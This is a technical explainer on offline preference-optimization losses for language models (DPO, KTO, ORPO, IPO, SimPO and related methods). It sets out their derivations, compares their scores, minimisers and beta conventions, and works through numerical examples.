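# DPO, KTO and ORPO: when offline preference methods share one objective, and what comparisons between them can show

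## How DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from preference data

Offline preference methods train a language model on a fixed set of answers that people, or other models, have marked as better or worse. The model writes no new answers during training. The best known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which a group at Stanford published in May 2023. Many variants followed, including Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), both from early 2024. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book on learning from human feedback, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or one of its variants.

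Each method has its own loss, the number that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. A paper that introduces a new loss usually reports that it beats the older ones, but it is hard to tell from the results alone whether this shows anything about the loss itself. Formulas that look unrelated can change a model in much the same way, while a different learning rate can make two runs of the same formula give very different results. The formulas therefore matter, and all of them start from the probability that a model gives to an answer.

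### The probability of an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer $y$ gives the probability of the whole answer, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

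Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it is in effect a rule for choosing an answer given a prompt.

Each token adds a zero or negative number to an answer's log-probability, so long answers get low log-probabilities whatever their quality. Ten tokens with probability one half each come to about −6.9, and twenty such tokens to −13.9. Dividing by length removes this effect, giving −0.69 per token for both answers. The result is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that this mean is no longer a strict probability. DPO and KTO use the sum of the token log-probabilities, while ORPO uses their average. For a 300-token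 answer, the sum is 300 times the average, which is a good reason not to reuse one method's settings for another.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use example answers, and most training pipelines run it before any preference learning. It minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over a set of good answers, which raises their probability, but the loss has no term for bad answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. The log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers rose together. Good and bad answers in one domain share much of their vocabulary and format, so a model that gets better at producing the good ones also gets better at producing the bad ones. To separate the two, the loss has to include the bad answers. The experiment was a pilot on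 one small model, but the explanation doesn't depend on model size.

A record in a preference dataset usually holds a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for winning and losing). A person can choose between the answers, but quite often another model does. For some of the experiments in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a ranking model called PairRM, and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a pair.

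### From pairs to the DPO loss

Learning from pairs requires some link between the quality of two answers and the chance that a rater picks one of them. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward response to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

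The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a separate reward model to the pairs. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to maximise reward minus beta times KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

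The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the SFT checkpoint from which training starts. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was fitted on, where its scores are accurate, and discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer, which can happen when reward is maximized without constraint. RLHF works, but it requires sampling answers throughout training, which is slow and often unstable.

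Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation begins with the best possible policy for a given reward. Fix a prompt. With the KL term written out, the objective is the expected value of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

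$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where the normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the expression above leaves $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

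The optimal policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose there are only two answers, with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. With $\beta=0.5$, which penalizes drift from the reference policy less, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08.

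For a real model this formula is no use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward now appears in terms of the policy that is optimal for it, and the one term that nobody can compute depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley-Terry model two answers to the same prompt enter only through the difference of their rewards. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ therefore occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

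$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This holds in the two-answer example, where at $\beta=1$ the log-ratios are 0.29 and −0.71. Their difference is 1, which equals the gap between the rewards.

What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and to choose its weights so that the recorded preferences become as likely as possible. That is the DPO loss:

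$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO scores an answer by $s_\theta$, the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every margin is zero and every pair contributes $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the loss. Training lowers the loss by increasing the margins.

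Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model can be written as such a log-ratio, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, so the method loses no generality. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) restate in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preference data perfectly and the reward model reaches the optimum of its own loss. Real datasets with one verdict per pair are some way from meeting these conditions. The derivation also leaves open which reference policy to use. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that generated the answers or, when they have no access to it, train a substitute on the chosen answers.

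### KTO: single answers with a good or bad label

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. It therefore cannot use a thumbs-down from a user who has judged only one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that such binary labels are more abundant than comparisons and cheaper and faster to collect, and they designed a loss to use them.

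They took its shape from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people value uncertain outcomes. People measure an outcome against a reference point, their sensitivity fades with distance from that point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size (2.25 times more for the median participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with gambles). The original value function contains an exponent that makes optimisation numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function. The score is the same log-ratio as in DPO:

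$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\big)$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

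The symbol $\lambda_y$ stands for $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, whichever applies, and only keeps the loss from going negative.

KTO compares an answer's score with the reference point $z_0$, whereas DPO compares it with the score of the rejected answer. Since KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own answers, $z_0$ is the average score of the current policy's answers, and a desirable answer counts as a gain only if it scores higher than that. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda_D=1$ and a desirable answer has a score of 20. If $z_0$ is 5, the loss on this answer is 0.18. If training has raised $z_0$ to 20 as well, the loss is 0.5, the same as if neither had increased. Ethayarajh and colleagues intend this effect. They argue that bluntly raising the score also raises the KL term and makes no progress, so the model has to learn what makes the answer desirable.

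In practice, KTO uses a rough estimate of the reference point, because sampling from the policy during training would be slow. The implementation takes a small batch, matches each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, averages the scores of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. No gradient flows through the estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased. They also note that it soon approaches zero when the reference policy has already had SFT on the same desirable answers, and that one may then set $z_0=0$. How much the reference point contributes therefore depends on how the model was trained before KTO.

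The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, both 1 by default, can be adjusted for unbalanced data. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, so a dataset with ten bad answers for every good one would use $\lambda_U=1$ and a $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. They found this interval by experiment, and they suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks where avoiding bad answers matters most, such as preventing toxic output.

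Most academic preference datasets consist of pairs, which KTO can use by treating each pair as one desirable and one undesirable example. Ethayarajh and colleagues rightly call this assumption naive, because the losing answer may still be decent. To check that KTO doesn't depend on paired data, they used it to train Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, keeping only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. This model's answers beat the dataset's own target answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. The result is decent evidence that KTO works without pairs, but because the 90% intervals extend almost four points either way and overlap, it is only weak evidence that KTO works better than DPO.

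### ORPO: no reference policy and no separate SFT stage

Hong and colleagues had a different cost in mind. DPO normally needs an SFT stage first, and then a second, frozen model alongside the one in training. Their pilot experiment, in which SFT lifted the rejected answers along with the chosen ones, suggested a shortcut: do the SFT, and add a mild penalty on the rejected answer in the same step. The penalty uses the odds of an answer. Writing $P_\theta$ for the length-normalised probability,

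$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The term before $\lambda$ is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The preference term after it falls as the log-odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one, so the log-odds are ORPO's score. If $P_\theta$ is 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1, the margin is $\log 4\approx1.39$, and the preference term is 0.22 before weighting. $P_\theta$ is a per-token average, and the real probability of any long answer is close to zero, so odds of 4 do not mean that the model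 is four times as likely to write the answer as not to write it, which is how Hong and colleagues interpret them.

The weight $\lambda$ is small in the ORPO paper's main experiments (0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2), so ORPO as published is mostly SFT with a small penalty on the rejected answer.

Like ORPO, DPO can train without keeping a reference model in memory. Lambert points out that a DPO user can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities once, before training, and store them, which halves peak memory. ORPO still removes the separate SFT stage, but its loss has no term that anchors the policy to the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues observe that ORPO's log-odds score also isn't derived from the RLHF objective the way DPO's log-ratio is. They call ORPO a one-stage method because it combines SFT and preference learning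 in one loss, and they call methods such as DPO two-stage because preference learning follows SFT.

### IPO, SimPO and the several meanings of beta

Two further losses turn up in nearly every comparison. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, keeps DPO's margin but pulls it towards a finite target, because when one answer always wins in the data, DPO's optimum gives the loser zero probability however large $\beta$ is:

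$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), from Meng and colleagues, drops the reference policy, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, and demands a lead of at least $\gamma$:

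$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The $\tau$ in IPO weights the KL penalty, as $\beta$ does in the derivation of DPO, and software tends to call it beta too. Hugging Face's open-source training library, TRL, offers IPO as a setting of its DPO trainer. The *TRL documentation* describes beta in that setting as the reciprocal of the gap between the two log-ratios (the target in the formula is half the reciprocal of beta). When the same trainer uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin is wide enough, beta is the reciprocal of the required margin. ORPO's published loss has no beta, but Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that some codebases use the name for the weight $\lambda$. They also add a $\beta$ to ORPO that multiplies the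 log-odds inside the logistic function, and the original loss corresponds to $\beta=1$.

Beta values don't carry over between methods, even where beta has the same place in the formula. Meng and colleagues recommend between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, whose score is a per-token average, while Ethayarajh and colleagues use 0.1 as the default for KTO, whose score is a sum over the whole answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues also note that the best settings for DPO may not suit KTO. Formulas copied between papers can also contain errors. In the table of losses in *SimPO*, the KTO term for the rejected answer has a plus sign, but in the original KTO loss it has a minus sign. Minimising the version with the plus sign would make rejected answers more likely.

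### The five losses side by side

A pairwise loss depends only on the margin between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each answer, so the absolute level of each score matters. Adding 5 to the scores of both answers in a pair leaves the DPO loss unchanged, but it changes the KTO loss unless $z_0$ moves by the same amount. Gorbatovski and colleagues class DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO as pairwise. KTO is not on their list, but it fits the definition of a pointwise loss. In ORPO, only the preference term is pairwise, since the SFT term depends on the chosen answer alone.

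| Method | Data | Score of an answer | Reference policy | Type of loss | Hyperparameters in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Log-ratio of policy to reference, summed over tokens | Yes | Pairwise | $\beta$ |
| KTO | Single answers labelled good or bad | Same log-ratio, measured from $z_0$ | Yes | Pointwise | $\beta$, $\lambda_D$, $\lambda_U$ |
| ORPO | Pairs | Log-odds of the length-normalised probability | No | Pairwise, plus an SFT term | $\lambda$ ("beta" in some code) |
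| IPO | Pairs | Same log-ratio as DPO | Yes | Pairwise | $\tau$ ("beta" in TRL) |
| SimPO | Pairs | Average log-probability per token | No | Pairwise | $\beta$, $\gamma$ |

Researchers mostly compare models trained with these losses using a judge model, a language model (often a version of GPT-4) that picks which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the trained model's answer over a baseline's, so it depends on the judge, baseline and prompts as well as on the trained model. In AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline.

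## Derivations: when two losses share a formula or a solution

Researchers who say that two preference methods have "the same objective" can mean one of three things. Two losses have the same formula if renaming symbols or fixing a parameter turns one into the other, so that they have equal values for every policy and dataset. They have the same minimiser if the same policy minimises both, even if their values differ for other policies. They have the same training step if, at any given policy, they change the model's weights in the same way, apart from a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb.

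Two losses with the same formula have the same minimiser and the same training step, but sharing a minimiser doesn't guarantee sharing a training step, or vice versa. For example, $(m-3)^2$ and $(m-3)^4$ are both smallest at $m=3$, but the fourth power is 18 times as steep as the square at $m=0$ and only twice as steep at $m=2$, so no fixed change to the learning rate makes their steps agree. $(m-3)^2$ and $3(m-1)^2$ have the same slope at $m=0$, but their minimisers are $m=3$ and $m=1$. Algebra is enough to check whether two losses share a formula or a minimiser.

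### One margin, many curves

Predicting which of two answers a rater will pick is a yes-or-no classification problem, and statisticians have studied those for decades. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, build their framework (GPO for short) on this observation. They label a pair +1 if the first answer wins and −1 if it loses, and predict the label from the sign of the difference between two rewards. The natural loss would be the number of wrong signs, but that count is flat almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The usual remedy is a convex function $f$ that is high where the sign is wrong and low where it is right. Tang and colleagues then make the same substitution as in DPO, putting beta times the margin in place of the reward difference:

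$$\mathcal{L}_f=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta\,m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

With the logistic function $f(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, which equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, the GPO loss is exactly the DPO loss. The squared function $f(z)=(z-1)^2$ gives IPO. The hinge function $f(z)=\max(0,1-z)$ gives SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), although the original 2023 SLiC loss also had a supervised term that GPO leaves out.

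This loss matches the IPO loss when $\beta=2\tau$, up to a constant factor of $\beta^2$ that doesn't move the minimum. Since $(\beta m-1)^2=\beta^2(m-1/\beta)^2$, it pulls the margin $m$ towards $1/\beta$, where the original IPO formula has $1/(2\tau)$. A value of $\beta$ copied directly into $\tau$, or the reverse, is therefore off by a factor of two.

Besides convexity, Tang and colleagues require only that $f'(0)<0$. Training starts with every margin at zero, and at that point a larger margin has to lower the loss. They list three more functions from the statistics literature that no preference method had yet used: the exponential loss behind the AdaBoost algorithm, a truncated version of the square, and the Savage loss, $1/(1+e^{z})^2$. (The Savage loss isn't actually convex, as its curvature turns negative once $z$ falls below about −0.69.)

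DPO and IPO compute the same margin from the same four log-probabilities, but they do not strictly share a formula because they use different functions to turn that margin into a loss.

### One curve, several scores

One can also keep the logistic curve and change the score. For any score $s(x,y)$, define

$$\mathcal{L}_s=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\,]-\gamma\big)\Big]$$

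If $s$ is the log-ratio to the reference policy and $\gamma=0$, this is DPO. If $s$ is the log-odds, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, it is ORPO's preference term. If $s$ is the average log-probability per token, it is SimPO. In a model that outputs the score directly, all three become the same loss when SimPO's offset $\gamma$ is set to zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues used this equivalence in a toy experiment, in which a small network took a prompt and an answer, each represented by a single number, and returned a score. They had no reason to test the three losses separately there and called all of them "DPO". In language models, therefore, DPO, SimPO and ORPO's preference term differ in how they turn token probabilities into a score, and in SimPO's offset.

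SimPO's score is closer to DPO's than it looks, since, as Gorbatovski and colleagues note, one can treat SimPO as a method with a uniform reference policy. Let the reference give each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/V$ at every step. An answer then has a reference probability of $V^{-|y|}$, and its log-ratio per token is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{V^{-|y|}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\log V$$

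The term $\log V$ is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the margin. SimPO is therefore DPO with a uniform reference policy, length normalisation and an offset. Without length normalisation, the term would not cancel when the answers differ in length. Each extra token in the chosen answer would add $\log V$ to the margin, or about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. With a uniform reference, the KL penalty in DPO's derivation would also pull the policy towards random text instead of the SFT model.

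An example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose a chosen and a rejected answer have ten tokens each. The chosen answer has a log-probability of −10 under the policy and −11 under the reference, and the rejected answer has −12 under the policy and −11.5 under the reference.

| Score | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the reference (DPO) | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
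| Average log-probability per token (SimPO) | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Log-odds of the length-normalised probability (ORPO) | −0.54 | −0.84 | 0.30 |

Much of this gap is a difference in scale, which beta can correct. With $\beta=0.1$ for DPO, 2 for SimPO and 1 for ORPO, the inputs to the logistic function are 0.15, 0.4 and 0.30 (before SimPO's offset). But beta can't correct a difference in sign. If the reference log-probabilities were −9 and −12.5, the policy would favour the chosen answer less strongly than the reference does. DPO's margin would be −1.5, and the other two margins wouldn't change. The pair would then be misranked under DPO but correctly ranked under SimPO and ORPO.

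ORPO's margin in the table is also one and a half times SimPO's, although both start from the same per-token probabilities. The log-odds of a probability $P$ are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\log P-\log(1-P)$$

When $P$ is 0.01, the second term adds 0.01, so log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal. At 0.37, the value for the chosen answer in the example, it adds 0.46, and at 0.9 it adds 2.3. The margin depends on how fast this term grows. A small rise in $\log P$ raises the log-odds by $1/(1-P)$ times as much, which is a factor of 1.01 at $P=0.01$, 1.6 at 0.37 and 10 at 0.9.

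The probability of a whole answer is nearly always tiny (about 0.00005 for the chosen one here), so log-odds computed from it would nearly equal its log-probability. ORPO instead computes log-odds from the length-normalised probability, which is much larger. The SFT term in ORPO's loss raises that probability further, which widens the gap between log-odds and log-probability.

### ORPO, ASFT and binary cross-entropy

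ORPO has a close relative in Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), another one-stage method from 2024. Write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the length-normalised probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and $o_w$ and $o_l$ for their log-odds. The ASFT loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-\log P_w-\lambda\big[\log\sigma(o_w)+\log\sigma(-o_l)\big]$$

The odds in this formula turn out to be superfluous. The logistic function undoes the log-odds, so $\sigma(o)=P$ and $\sigma(-o)=1-P$. With these two identities Gorbatovski and colleagues reduce the loss to

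$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-(1+\lambda)\log P_w-\lambda\log(1-P_l)$$

Apart from the SFT term, this is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a classifier, with the chosen answer labelled 1 and the rejected answer labelled 0.

The same identities, applied to ORPO's preference term, give

$$-\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)=-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)+\log\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The first two terms on the right are ASFT's. If $P_w$ and $P_l$ are treated as the probabilities of two independent events, the bracket in the third term is the probability that exactly one of them happens. ORPO's preference term is then the negative log of the probability that the chosen response's event happened, given that exactly one did. In the ten-token example, the ASFT terms come to 1.36, the third term is −0.80, and ORPO's preference term is 0.55. The bracket can't exceed 1, so its logarithm is never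 positive and ORPO's loss is never above ASFT's.

Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that $-\log P_w$, the SFT loss, already appears inside both preference terms. They suspected that the separate SFT term might be redundant, which is one reason they moved SFT into its own stage. The algebra is consistent with this for ASFT, where removing the SFT term only changes the weight on $-\log P_w$ from $1+\lambda$ to $\lambda$. The argument is weaker for ORPO, because the correction can cancel $-\log P_w$, so the preference term alone doesn't keep the chosen answer likely. For example, the odds ratio is 4 and the preference term is 0.22 both when $P_w=0.5$ and $P_l=0.2$ and when $P_w=0.05$ and $P_l=0.013$, although the chosen answer's per-token probability is a tenth as high in the second case.

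### Whether two losses have the same minimiser

Two losses with different formulas could still lead to the same policy. GPO's Theorem 1 can easily be misread as showing that they do. Tang and colleagues prove that a policy which minimises $\mathcal{L}_f$ also maximises the RLHF objective, reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence, for a reward function that minimises the matching reward-model loss $\mathbb{E}[f(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))]$. Any reward function can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so reward differences equal $\beta$ times margins. The reward-model loss and the policy loss are therefore equal, and the best reward function corresponds to the best policy.

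This extends the DPO derivation to every $f$ in the family without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. But $f$ also determines the reward, so changing $f$ generally changes the best reward and hence the best policy.

A single pair is enough to show this. Suppose that raters prefer one of two answers 70% of the time, and let $m$ be that answer's margin over the other. The expected loss is $0.7f(\beta m)+0.3f(-\beta m)$. With the logistic function its derivative is zero when $\sigma(\beta m)=0.7$, so under DPO

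$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx\frac{0.847}{\beta}$$

For IPO in its original form, with $\beta$ written for $\tau$, the expected loss is $0.7\big(m-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2+0.3\big(m+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, which is smallest at

$$m=\frac{0.7-0.3}{2\beta}=\frac{0.2}{\beta}$$

The same calculation works for the other functions and for other rates of agreement among raters. The table gives the best value of $\beta m$ for each $f$, using Tang and colleagues' definitions. Their $\beta$ for IPO is twice the original, so the IPO entry at 70% agreement is 0.40.

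| $f$ | Method | 70% prefer one answer | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | 0.85 | 2.20 | No finite optimum |
| Squared | IPO | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Hinge | SLiC | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Exponential | None | 0.42 | 1.10 | No finite optimum |
| Truncated square | None | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 or more |
| Savage | None | 0.85 | 2.20 | No finite optimum |

Under the logistic loss, the reward gap between the two answers is the log-odds of winning. Tang and colleagues show that under the squared loss, an answer's reward is, up to a constant, its chance of beating a random answer from the data. If both answers are equally common and a tie counts as half a win, these chances are 60% and 40%, and the difference between them is IPO's 0.2. Under the hinge loss, the reward gap depends only on which answer wins more often.

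The resulting policies can be quite different. If these are the only two answers and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, then with $\beta=1$ the best policy gives the better answer a probability of 70% under DPO and 55% under IPO. With $\beta=0.1$, the probabilities are 99.98% and 88%.

No single conversion of beta makes IPO's margins match DPO's on a dataset whose pairs have different preference rates. When one response is preferred 70% of the time, IPO (in its original form) reaches DPO's margin if its beta is 0.236 times as large as DPO's. At 90%, the factor is 0.182. The factor approaches one quarter as the preference rate approaches 50%. Expanding the losses around the reference policy, as Tang and colleagues do to study regularisation, gives the same figure.

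Different formulas sometimes have the same minimiser. The Savage loss has the same optimum as DPO in every column, because both are smallest when $\sigma(\beta m)$ equals the share of raters who prefer the answer. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this equality holds for all pairs at once.

ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's, and Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude from this that minimising ASFT "automatically minimizes" ORPO. A bound alone doesn't establish this, and the 70% pair is a counterexample. Without the SFT terms, ASFT's loss is smallest when the two answers have $P$ equal to 0.7 and 0.3, which puts their log-odds 1.69 apart. ORPO's preference term is smallest when they are 0.847 apart. At ASFT's optimum, ORPO's term is 0.68, which is above its minimum of 0.61 and only slightly below the 0.69 of a model that doesn't distinguish between the answers.

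Results about minimisers also have limited implications for a real model because the loss constrains only answers in the dataset. Suppose three answers have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and raters have compared only the first two, with 70% preferring the first. With $\beta=1$, the policy (0.56, 0.24, 0.20) minimises the DPO loss, but so does (0.07, 0.03, 0.90), which produces the unrated third answer 90% of the time. Theorem 1 still holds, because the third answer's reward is equally undetermined, but the loss then has many minimisers, including very different policies.

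The other condition concerns the data. Most preference datasets have one verdict per pair, so the last column of the table applies and DPO has no finite optimum. A training run stops at a finite margin that depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how much the pairs have in common. If no run reaches the minimiser that two losses share, sharing it is weak evidence that the trained models will be alike.

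### Wider frameworks and what they assume

Later frameworks try to cover more methods by making other parts of the loss adjustable. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, make the target adjustable. A verdict records which answer is better, and their method (RPO) also uses how much better it is, according to a separate reward model $r^\star$. The loss is a distance $\mathbb{D}$ between beta times the policy's margin and the reward model's:

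$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\mathbb{D}\big[\,\beta m_\theta\,\big\|\,\eta\,r^\star(x,y_w)-\eta\,r^\star(x,y_l)\,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ sets the scale of the reward. Sun and colleagues consider two distances. The first is half the squared difference, which gives IPO when the target is one half. The second is the KL divergence between the two numbers after the logistic function has turned them into probabilities of winning. With an infinite target, this gives DPO, which therefore treats each label as certain. A finite target gives cDPO, a variant for noisy labels in which one specifies the chance $c$ that a label is correct. With $c=0.7$, cDPO has the same optimum as DPO on a pair with a 70% preference.

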